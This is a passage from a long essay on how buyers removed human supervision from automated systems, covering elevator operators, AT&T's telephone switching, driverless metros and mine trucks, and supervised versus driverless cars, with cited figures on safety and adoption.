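A popular explanation for the long delay is that passengers were afraid. In the usual version, told by Henn (2015) in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, automatic elevators appeared in 1900, but people who found no operator inside walked straight back out. Then New York's operators went on strike in 1945, and building owners demanded a change. The industry won passengers over with advertisements, a soothing recorded voice and a red stop button. Gizmodo repeated the story, writing that "everything changed" in 1945.

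According to the historian Joshua Freeman, in *Working-Class New York*, 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other building workers went on strike on 24 September, after a long dispute over whether owners would accept a contract recommended by a wartime labour panel. For a week, more than 1.5 million people stayed at home or milled around the streets. Henn says the strike cost New York $100 million in taxes, but Freeman gives that figure as the loss to the economy and puts the fall in federal tax collections at $8 million a day, or $56 million over a full week.

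The evidence that the strike brought in automatic elevators is much weaker. In 1945 owners could not yet buy a system that ran a busy office tower well without operators. The recorded voices came later still, from Westinghouse in 1954 and Otis in 1955, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. New York had also had an earlier elevator strike. *Elevator Men Quit, N. Y. Climbs Stairs*, a newspaper report apparently from just after the First World War, describes people climbing to offices as high as the thirtieth floor. Operators kept their jobs for decades after that strike, presumably because owners had no suitable replacement.

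Automatic elevators would not have kept the whole city open during the 1945 strike. Porters and doormen could still have picketed the buildings, and many workers would not cross a picket line. A quarter of a million clothing workers stayed out, following what Freeman calls an unwritten law against crossing picket lines, and Parziale's (2021) thesis on the strike also emphasises this solidarity. An arbitrator eventually gave the strikers favourable terms, and after that week many owners must have wanted to depend less on operators.

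The evidence that people feared elevators without operators is better for the 1950s than for 1900. In 1954 *The New Yorker* described the public as "leery" of self-service elevators and reported that owners of new buildings would keep operators in automatic cars until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. If so, some owners were paying for supervision mainly to reassure people. The article was light-hearted and about one building, but it was written at the time. Henn's evidence for 1900 is a remark Gray made more than a century later, and Otis was already selling elevators without attendants to households by 1900.

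Some engineers had doubts too. Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, thought elevators without operators were impractical in busy office buildings, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. In 1950 he applied for a patent on a system that put a television camera in each car and had operators at a console ask passengers where they were going and press the buttons for them. Automatic dispatching largely resolved his concern, which was about traffic.

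Building codes probably explain some of the early delay. New York did not allow self-service elevators in apartment buildings until the 1920s, according to CooperatorNews' *Elevator Repair and Replacement*. New York City's *Article 14. Elevators* (1938) required an operator on most powered passenger elevators but exempted automatic ones. So when automatic systems suitable for offices went on sale, the city's code no longer required them to have operators.

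A New York rule had limited elevators to 700 feet a minute because of what human operators could manage. The Empire State Building's architects wanted 1,200. At that speed a car passes a 12-foot storey every 0.6 seconds, leaving an operator very little time to judge a stop. Otis installed elevators that could go faster and ran them at 700 until the city changed the rule. Automatic controls made the higher speed safe, although operators still rode in the cars.

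Union contracts may have slowed dismissals, but they did not prevent them. Freeman puts the peak of New York labour's power between the early 1950s and the mid-1970s, yet the city lost more than 70% of its elevator operators in the first part of that period. Fear may have led some owners to keep operators for a few more years in the 1950s. For most of the previous half-century, owners probably kept them because automatic elevators could not handle rush hour.

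### Stop buttons, door sensors and telephones

Passengers could still stop the elevator after the operator was removed. Otis's 1902 brochure for home elevators shows a stop button in the car, which also let the passenger choose a different floor. The first big-city elevator regulations came about a decade later, so Otis probably included the button by choice. These elevators also had door contacts that kept the car from moving while a door was open. Buyers accepted both features, though they may not have been able to order an elevator without them.

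Stopping is a safe response to most elevator faults. The brake holds the car, and a separate mechanical device stops it if it goes too fast or the cables go slack. The passengers may be stuck, but they do not need to know what went wrong. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and stopping did not undo Knight Capital's trades.

Besides safety, building owners had a commercial reason to buy door sensors. By 1960 Otis was selling doors that detected passengers electronically and reversed before touching them. It advertised the doors in Hong Kong mainly as a way to speed up traffic in busy buildings (Otis, 1960).

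Whatever owners would have chosen, New York City's *Section 27-994*, part of a later code, requires any elevator that ever runs without an operator to have an audible emergency signal and, except in some residential buildings, a telephone. From 1955, the national code also required passenger elevators to cope with a 25% overload, because there was often no operator in the car to prevent overcrowding.

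### The one occupation on Bessen's list

In a 2016 working paper, the economist James Bessen examined why some of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010. He attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation, according to Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. He attributed another 32 to falling demand and five to technological obsolescence, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boarding-house keepers as an example of falling demand and telegraph operators as an example of obsolescence.

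Bessen counted occupations, not jobs, so an occupation that shrank from a million workers to a thousand would count as a survivor. Telephone operators, for example, stayed on the census list even though machines had taken over most of their work. The reason an occupation disappeared is also partly a matter of judgment. Telephones made telegraph operators obsolete, but telephones relied increasingly on automatic switches, so automation could be considered part of the cause. The count also could not include occupations that disappeared before 1950.

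Even so, it suggests that buyers rarely remove a whole occupation, probably because most jobs include something the machine cannot do. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in an economic model. If a technology takes over only some of a job's tasks, workers can spend more time on the others, so demand for them falls less and may even rise. If it takes over all the tasks, demand falls sharply, as in their example of automatic telephone switching.

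### AT&T's slow changeover

At a manual telephone exchange, an operator asked callers whom they wanted and plugged in a cord to connect the two lines. At an automatic exchange, callers dialled the number and switches made the connection. According to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, the inventor Almon Strowger offered such a system to AT&T's Bell companies, which did not reply. Bell's managers valued their operators' flexibility and thought dialling pushed work onto the customer. They used automatic equipment only as a stopgap in places too small to justify an operator.

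AT&T began automating its telephone exchanges in the late 1910s, about thirty years after the invention of mechanical switching. It converted more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, according to *Answering the Call of Automation*. Federal statistics cited in Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* show that automatic switching reached 75% of US telephones only in 1950. AT&T did not finish the conversion until the 1970s.

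The delay is surprising because operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, so the potential saving was large. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that the main obstacle was that switching was closely tied to almost everything else the company did. Removing operators affected telephones, numbering and billing, and new automatic exchanges had to work with the manual ones still around them. AT&T began to automate only after it had adapted the technology and its organisation.

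Even then, automatic switching initially paid only in larger cities. It spread as the equipment improved and local networks grew. Manual switching was especially expensive in big cities because an operator could reach only so many sockets. A big city therefore needed several exchanges, and a call between two of them typically needed an operator at each end. If a city has *k* exchanges of equal size and people call each other at random, the average number of operators per call is

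2 − 1/*k*

A town with one exchange needs one operator per call. A city with two exchanges needs 1.5 on average, and a city with ten needs 1.9. So a town might reasonably keep its operators for years after a city had replaced its own.

Competition does not explain well when Bell automated. Independent telephone companies installed automatic exchanges from the 1890s, yet Bell kept its operators for another two decades and still came to dominate the industry. By the time it automated, it had little competition in most places. Hendrycks expects firms that keep people in the loop to lose to those that do not, but Bell's own costs gave it enough reason to automate even without competitive pressure.

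Much of the harm from automation fell on the operators, and AT&T could leave it out of its calculations. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* compared cities that automated at different times. Most of the operator jobs disappeared, but later groups of young women were no less likely to be employed, because clerical and service work grew. Women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work ten years later.

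### Cheap mistakes and a daily saving

Taking a passenger to the sixth floor and connecting a telephone call are both narrow tasks with a definite end. The passenger or caller usually notices a mistake at once and loses a minute or so. In the buyer's calculation, *L* is therefore small for a wrong floor or a wrong number. It is much larger if an elevator moves with its doors open, but *p* is small because door contacts prevent most of those accidents without an operator. The buyer also saves the operator's wage, *w*, every day.

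Owners who removed operators still kept tight limits on the machine. An elevator cannot leave its shaft, much as a driverless train cannot leave its track. Codes now require many of an elevator's other limits, so owners don't keep them purely by choice, but those limits cost little and rarely prevent people from using the elevator.

Landlords saved the operator's wage, but some apartment tenants missed the security of having someone watch who came in. The 1963 news report described young women who would not board an empty automatic car, although police figures did not show that crime had risen.

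New York's rent regulators sometimes intervened. They allowed one landlord to automate its elevators only on ten conditions, two of which the landlord challenged in *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver*, decided by Judge Aurelio in 1957. Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Replace Manually Operated Elevator with Automatic Elevator* describes a later case in which the landlord could automate only if it employed the former operators as doormen and kept the same number of staff. The tenants still appealed, arguing that the building would be less secure.

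## Driverless metros and mine trucks: unattended vehicles on closed routes

Like an elevator, a metro train follows a fixed route and stops at set places, yet most metro lines still have drivers, while hardly any elevators have operators. Engineers had largely automated the driving by the late 1960s, but someone still had to watch for people on the track. Mining companies later faced the same problem with trucks that weigh hundreds of tonnes when loaded.

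### The grades of train automation

An international standard grades trains by how much of the work staff still do. The table condenses the version in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail safety regulator.

| Grade | Accelerating and braking | Watching the track | Doors | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, who also judges the distance to other trains | Driver | Staff | Staff |
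| 1 | Driver, while signals keep trains apart | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 2 | System | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 3 | System | System | Attendant or system | Attendant |
| 4 | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both |

At grade 2, the driver presses a button and the train drives itself to the next station. The driver watches the track and can stop the train, so this is supervised automation. A grade 4 train drives in much the same way, but with no staff on board. People in a control room oversee the whole line, but nobody watches any one train continuously, so the train is unattended.

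London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, is at grade 3. An attendant rides in the passenger area and closes the doors, though the regulator says the trains could technically run without one. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some metros choose to use attendants even on grade 4 lines, so a line's grade shows what it can do without staff rather than whether it has any.

### What does the driver's job

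A train that enters a station at 60 km/h and brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared needs about 116 metres to stop, about the length of a large metro platform. If someone falls onto the track just in front of it, neither a driver nor a sensor can prevent the collision. Many driverless lines therefore have platform doors, which form a barrier along the platform edge and open only when a train is standing behind them.

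Under the British guidance, a train must not leave until the system confirms that every train door and platform door is closed, secured and clear. If the platform has no barrier, sensors must check the gap beside the train and the track ahead. On the open line, trains should detect obstacles where safety requires it and it is reasonably practicable. The detectors need a longer range at higher speeds, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

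Control-room staff do most of the remaining work. When a passenger sets off an alarm, the nearest camera's picture appears on a controller's screen, and the controller can talk with the passenger. If the train is between stations, the controller sends it on to the next place where help can reach it.

A train that has stopped for an obstacle should not restart until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause and confirmed that it is safe to continue. The operator has thus kept step-by-step approval for this one action, which is rare enough that approving it adds little work.

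In its guidance, the Office of Rail and Road asks for a driverless system to be at least as safe as one with drivers, so a British metro could remove its drivers if it paid for the equipment needed to meet that standard.

### Lille, Vancouver and Paris Line 14

Lille, in northern France, opened its driverless metro in 1983 with platform doors at every station. It seems to have chosen driverless trains because of cost. Its planners wanted short trains that ran very often, because short trains need smaller stations, but drivers' wages would have made that expensive. Suppose a line has to carry 6,000 people an hour and a round trip takes an hour. Trains that hold 600 people would run every six minutes and need ten drivers at a time, while trains that hold 200 would run every two minutes and need thirty. Without drivers, the small trains cost much less to run.

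Vancouver's SkyTrain opened in time for Expo 86, a world's fair about transport. The provincial government chose a Canadian driverless system partly to show it off, so politics mattered as well as running costs. Much of the first line runs on a viaduct, which keeps people away from the trains. The stations have no platform doors, but sensors beside the platforms stop the trains if someone falls onto the track. Roving attendants help passengers and deal with faults.

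Paris opened the driverless Line 14 in 1998, with platform doors, to relieve a badly overcrowded suburban line. Automation let the trains run closer together and reverse at the end of the line without waiting for a driver to walk to the other cab. Capacity was probably the main reason for automating the line. It also helped that the line was new, so no driver lost a job.

None of these three cities had a labour agreement to renegotiate for the line, and there is little sign that passengers' fears deterred any of them. The buyers were public authorities that chose automation themselves, though they had to satisfy safety officials.

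### Paris converted Line 1, and London kept its drivers

Line 1 is the oldest line in the Paris metro and one of the busiest. The operator, RATP, converted it to driverless operation between 2007 and 2012 without closing it for long. Workers installed the platform doors mostly at night, and for about a year trains with and without drivers shared the track. The project cost roughly €600 million, much of it for new trains. RATP could reuse the old trains on Line 4, which it has since converted too.

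RATP negotiated with its unions well in advance and promised the drivers other work, some of it supervising the automated line. The labour agreement influenced how the line was converted but did not prevent the conversion. RATP wanted a more regular service, fewer people on the track and the freedom to add trains at short notice. It may well have wanted protection from strikes too. During the pension strikes of December 2019, Lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the metro was closed or badly disrupted.

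Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves since it opened in 1968. Automation removed one job, because other Underground trains at the time carried both a guard and a driver. The remaining member of staff still works the doors, starts the train and handles emergencies, so the line has stayed at grade 2 automation for more than half a century while driverless metros opened elsewhere.

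Unions strongly oppose removing Underground drivers, but there are also physical and financial obstacles. The Victoria line has no platform doors, and its narrow tunnels have no side walkway for passengers leaving a stranded train. A leaked Transport for London analysis, reported around 2020, put the cost of making the whole Underground driverless at about £7 billion and called it poor value for money. If 3,500 drivers cost £90,000 each a year, removing all of them would save £315 million a year. The work would then take about 22 years to pay for itself, ignoring interest and assuming no attendants replaced the drivers.

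That sum leaves out some benefits, such as more frequent trains. The government later made further study of driverless trains a condition of funding, but cost seems to have been the main reason London has kept its drivers. If the money became available, a strike would probably be the next obstacle.

### About a third of new metro track

UITP, the international association of public transport operators, published the latest full worldwide count in *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). At the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had 2,279 km of grade 4 metro. Grade 4 lines made up 14% of the world's metro lines and 11% of total metro length, up from 6% of length ten years earlier.

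The automated share is much higher among new lines. By UITP's yearly totals, the world's metros grew by 3,161 km from the end of 2020 to the end of 2023. Automated lines grew by 1,002 km, equal to about 32% of that total, although the 1,002 km includes a little old track that operators converted.

Automated metros also grew faster than the industry expected, passing 2,200 km worldwide two years ahead of the forecast reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. According to that article, the early systems were mostly small, but growth then moved to medium and large ones.

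Definitions vary, however. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites another UITP study, which counted only 1,686 km of driverless lines in 2023 and projected more than 3,400 km by 2030.

China is now building driverless lines the fastest. CAMET's *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), a survey by the country's metro association, counts 69 fully automated urban rail lines at the end of 2025, totaling 1,976 km. They made up 15% of the network but 54% of the length that opened that year. Excluding trams and suburban lines, the share of newly opened length was 64%. Nearly all of the new automated length was grade 4.

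Chinese cities want greater efficiency and more frequent trains, according to Bačić's *China*. Saudi Arabia has also opened a system in Riyadh that is 176 km long (Gulf News, *List*, 2025). Adding only Riyadh and China's 2025 grade 4 openings to UITP's figure gives more than 2,900 km, so the total today is probably above 3,000 km.

Authorities building new metro lines have often chosen driverless trains, while most of those with old lines have kept drivers. A new line needs signalling, trains and stations anyway, so automation adds relatively little to the cost, whereas automating an old line means replacing much of its equipment early.

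### How a driverless mine truck works

Trucks in an open-pit mine carry ore and waste rock along private roads day and night. A central computer assigns each driverless truck a destination and a stretch of road, and satellite positioning keeps it on course. According to ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Minestar Command Enables Autonomous Hauling*, Caterpillar's trucks also sense obstacles and nearby staffed vehicles, then slow down or stop.

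The mine normally sets aside an area for these trucks, enclosed by earth banks or fences, with controlled entrances. Staffed vehicles that enter carry equipment that reports their position, and the system keeps the trucks out of an exclusion zone that moves with each staffed vehicle. Workers can stop nearby trucks with a radio kill switch. A truck also stops if it loses contact with the network.

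Controllers watch the whole fleet from a control room. Rio Tinto, an Anglo-Australian mining company, has its control room in Perth, about 1,500 km from its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, Western Australia. Other staff drive around the pit to clear fallen rocks and check on stopped trucks. The mine still pays for supervision, but spreads it over many machines, as Toyota did with its looms.

Mining companies began using driverless trucks commercially in 2008, seven years before Western Australia published a code of practice for them. As with factory fences, general safety law already required employers to protect their workers, so the exclusion zones were only partly the buyer's choice. The zones were also necessary because the early trucks' sensors were not reliable around people on foot.

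### How many trucks, and what the companies report

Counts of driverless trucks overlap, since a mining company's truck also appears in its manufacturer's total.

| | Trucks | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto | 305 | July 2025 | Trucks in its mines |
| Caterpillar | 827 | End of 2025 | Trucks working with its system |
| Komatsu | 1,000 | April 2026 | Largest class of truck, all put into service since 2008 |
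| World | 5,684 | July 2026 | Includes trucks that are only ready for autonomy |

The Rio Tinto figure comes from Mining Technology, which also reports 360 trucks for rival miner BHP. Caterpillar's chief executive gave the second figure, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026). The third is from Komatsu (2026), a Japanese manufacturer, and may include trucks since retired. The world total is from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), which counts 3,843 of the trucks in China, up from 2,090 a year earlier.

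The savings come mainly from keeping an expensive truck moving. Rio Tinto said in January 2018 that each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a staffed truck in 2017, with loading and hauling costs about 15% lower. That is nearly two extra hours a day, which is plausible because the trucks don't stop for meal breaks or shift changes. Mines also save on labour, since running one staffed truck around the clock takes about four drivers, and a remote mine has to fly them in and house them. According to Krishnan, Komatsu reports about 13% lower maintenance costs and 40% longer tyre and brake life.

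These are all company figures, and Komatsu sells the trucks. Mines that automate may improve their roads and planning at the same time, so automation may not account for all of the gains.

Caterpillar says in *Cat® Autonomy Solutions* (2026) that its driverless trucks have moved more than 11 billion tonnes without a reported injury. Taking drivers out of the trucks certainly protects them, but the claim comes without an injury rate for comparable staffed trucks. Driverless trucks can also endanger people in other vehicles. In August 2014, a driverless truck in Western Australia turned across the path of a staffed water truck. It detected the water truck and braked, but too late to avoid a collision.

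Renewals are better evidence that buyers are satisfied. In 2012, Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, became the first to use Caterpillar's system on a commercial scale. It has renewed the arrangement at three mines, according to Caterpillar (2026). Switching to another supplier would have been expensive, but Fortescue could have gone back to drivers.

Labour opposition has not stopped the switch to driverless mine trucks. Unions have been weak in the Pilbara since the 1980s and 1990s, which made the switch easier there. But in Canada, the oil sands company Suncor went ahead in 2018 over its union's objections and said it expected to lose about 400 jobs. It now has 140 driverless trucks at its main mines and at least 47 at another, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025).

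Smaller sites are a harder test because driverless trucks replace fewer drivers there. Caterpillar's first driverless quarry, run by the American company Luck Stone in Virginia, began with four trucks on a single shift. That would save four drivers, compared with about sixteen for four trucks in a round-the-clock mine. *Luck Stone, Caterpillar expand supply partnership* (Cassels, 2026) reports that Luck Stone has nevertheless ordered the system for two more sites.

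### Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains

Rio Tinto also runs driverless trains from its Pilbara mines to the coast. The first delivered ore in July 2018, after years of delay, and the company put the project's cost at $940 million. Each train is about 2.4 km long and carries around 28,000 tonnes. Drivers used to change over several times on a journey, and the company had to take them to and from the trains by road, so automation saved time as well as wages.

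The railway is private but too long to fence completely, and some roads cross it. Rio Tinto fitted the crossings with cameras and warning equipment, and controllers in Perth watch the trains. A loaded train needs so much distance to stop that a driver who saw a vehicle on the line could often do little except brake and sound the horn, so *p* in the buyer's calculation was already small for collisions of this kind.

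A driver might do more about other kinds of accident. In May 2024 one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains hit stationary wagons and derailed. Nobody was hurt, but the company had to pay for the damage.

### Who controls the route

Metro authorities and mining companies removed the driver where they could control who and what was on the route. They paid for platform doors, viaducts, gates and tracking equipment to get that control. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast fairly well, since the buyers gave up continuous supervision and accepted strict limits on where the machine could go. The buyer also bears more of the losses on a closed site. A mine truck that goes wrong will probably hit the mine's own equipment or block its own road, and a metro operator whose train injures a passenger can expect to pay compensation and close the line.

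However, buyers did not adopt these limits entirely by choice, and they loosen the ones that get in the way. An exclusion zone costs a mine money whenever a staffed vehicle has to wait or a truck has to stop for it. International Mining reports growing interest in collision-avoidance systems that would let staffed and driverless vehicles mix more freely, and says this is already happening in China. Hendrycks would expect this loosening, but these mines are replacing one limit with another, as buyers of collaborative robots did when they replaced the fence with a sensor that stops the arm.

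Some mines are also using trucks without cabs, which makes it harder to return to human drivers. EACON Mining Technology (2026), a Chinese supplier, announced in August that its system was running one with a 136-tonne payload at a mine in northern China. A mine's owner can still keep other people off its roads, which the owner of a driverless car on a public street cannot do.

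## Cars: assistance for owners, driverless rides for passengers

Unlike a mine truck, a self-driving car has to cope with cyclists, children and other drivers. Companies sell car owners assistance systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the owner watches the road, and they sell passengers single trips in driverless cars.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automated driving from level 0 to level 5. A level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but it is supervised, because the driver must watch the road the whole time. A level 3 car lets the driver look away until it asks for help. A level 4 car does all the driving unattended, but it is bounded, meaning it can do so only under certain conditions, such as within part of a city. A level 5 car could drive anywhere. Level 3 cars are very rare and level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash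 less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers.

The person who buys a level 2 car also supervises it, and usually takes the blame for a crash. A company that sells driverless rides runs the cars itself and is responsible for what they do.

### Google's abandoned highway system

In 2012 Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had a supervised system that could drive on freeways. Google saw it as a quick way to get a product on the market, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017).

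Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. Google lent cars to employees, who drove to the freeway, merged into traffic and then switched the system on. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was filming them. Crider (2020) adds that Google recruited dozens of people with long commutes and told them it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

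The employees liked the system. One woman said she now had enough energy after work to exercise and cook dinner. But the employees soon stopped watching the road. One man turned around at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. Others put on makeup or sent text messages, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who became Waymo's chief executive in 2015, said the company decided a couple of days after that to work only on cars that needed no help from a driver.

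Waymo had other reasons to prefer driverless cars, such as serving people who cannot drive, and it benefits from a story that makes its rivals' assistance systems look unsafe. But it has shown reporters the videos, so there is little reason to doubt its account of how the employees behaved.

A driver who has stopped paying attention needs time to understand what is happening before taking over. Waymo cites one study in which this took five to eight seconds and another in which some people took up to 17. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 500 feet in five seconds and 1,600 feet in 17.

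Drivers can correct a supervised car's mistakes, but they pay less attention as the machine gets better, so a more reliable system can crash more often. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, and its nervous driver catches 999 of every 1,000. The car crashes once in 100,000 miles. A second system is a hundred times more reliable, making an error every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver catches only 80% of them. That car crashes once in 50,000 miles, twice as often as the first.

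Without its bored driver, the second car would crash even more often, once every 10,000 miles. So Google's trial was a good reason not to sell the supervised system, but it did not show that the car could drive alone. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020, in Phoenix.

### What drivers do while the car steers

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since studied drivers outside the industry. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people drove a Volvo with a level 2 system for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures, which IIHS published after finding errors in its coding of the videos.

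*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two larger studies. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with partial automation on than without it. The group with the newest software was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it.

The second study followed 14 people as they drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. None had used such a system before. Autopilot checked for attention with a sensor in the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 of these went beyond the first reminder, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12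 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time and go back to what they were doing. The lockout was a hard limit, but drivers could avoid it by nudging the wheel without paying attention, much as Citigroup's trader clicked through pop-ups with very little thought.

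The studies used small groups of volunteers, and none measured whether inattention led to more crashes. Newer cars often track the driver's eyes with a camera, which is harder to fool. Transport specialists still ranked motorists' misuse of driver assistance among the biggest risks to road safety in a survey described in Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026).

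Airline pilots supervise automation too, but they have years of training, a colleague beside them and usually more than a few seconds to react. Unlike airlines, car owners buy automation in large part to concentrate less, so a strict attention monitor makes the product less appealing.

### Mercedes tries the middle

Mercedes-Benz openly tried to sell drivers the chance to look away from the road. Its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. The driver had to stay awake and take over within about ten seconds when the car signaled. In the United States, the system worked only on certain freeways, in heavy traffic at up to 40 miles an hour, during the day and in good weather.

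An American customer paid $2,500 a year. A driver who spent half an hour in suitable traffic on 200 days a year would get 100 hours of free time at $25 an hour, but the hourly cost would rise to $125 if the driver met such traffic for only six minutes on each of those days.

The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build. The company began promoting a level 2 system that also works on city streets. So most buyers who could choose less supervision didn't pay for it, but they may have objected more to the 40-mile-an-hour limit than to the idea.

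Level 3 is also awkward for manufacturers. They take on more responsibility for crashes while the system is driving, but still depend on a distracted person to take over. Some drivers in research that Waymo cited would have missed a ten-second deadline for doing so.

### Uber's and Cruise's accidents

Companies developing level 4 cars also need supervisors during testing. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

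Uber's test car had a paid supervisor, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, which saved the second supervisor's wage. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the supervisor later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The worst accident at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), involved a car with nobody inside supervising it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but a person in the driver's seat would probably have known to stay put. Removing the driver therefore probably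 made this accident worse, even if bored supervisors are unreliable.

Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Among its reasons, the state said the company had misrepresented the accident by not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere. GM ended its funding in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars.

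### Waymo's rides and crash record

Waymo is by far the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. It has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives the total as 14 cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports 13 metropolitan areas and cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

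California requires companies to report their rides. Waymo completed 1,528,823 there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The state accounted for roughly 56% of Waymo's driverless miles in the second quarter. If its cars elsewhere carried as many passengers per mile, Waymo provided a little under 600,000 rides a week nationally in that quarter.

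Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. An independent IIHS comparison used about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report, because companies must report even small scrapes that most drivers never mention to the police.

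| Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers | IIHS: crashes a person would report to police | Waymo: crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | 68% lower | 82% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The columns differ partly because they cover different crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Its Austin sample was small. Waymo also adjusts the human figures for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where it drives most, and both adjustments involve some guesswork.

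These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. They are much weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 Americans die on the roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. The evidence is also limited because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

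### Tesla sells both products

Tesla's level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), handles city streets as well as freeways. Tesla reported about 1.1 million paying customers for it at the end of 2025. The driver remains responsible, but Tesla can share liability. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and ordered the company to pay $243 million.

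Regulators have pressed Tesla to supervise its drivers more strictly, while customers have wanted less supervision. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, after the federal safety agency found the checks inadequate. In November 2025 Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost ready to let people text while the car drove, which he called "the killer app" because it was what people wanted to do. A seller loosening supervision because it gets in the customer's way is close to what Hendrycks predicts.

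Tesla began offering driverless taxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without supervision until August 2026, as Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offers rides with no employee in the car, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). All seven are in Texas or Florida.

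In one October week, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without an employee aboard, slightly more than Waymo's weekly average there of 406,000. Musk said it "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the Waymo figure was an average from April to June. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationally in that period, about seven times Tesla's best week. Tesla has since announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised miles.

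Tesla says customers could receive the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, by the end of 2026, but they would not be able to use it yet, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026). Once they can use it, private owners will have their first real chance to buy a driverless car, and their choices will be better evidence of demand than anything available now.

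### Did the safer companies win because they were safer?

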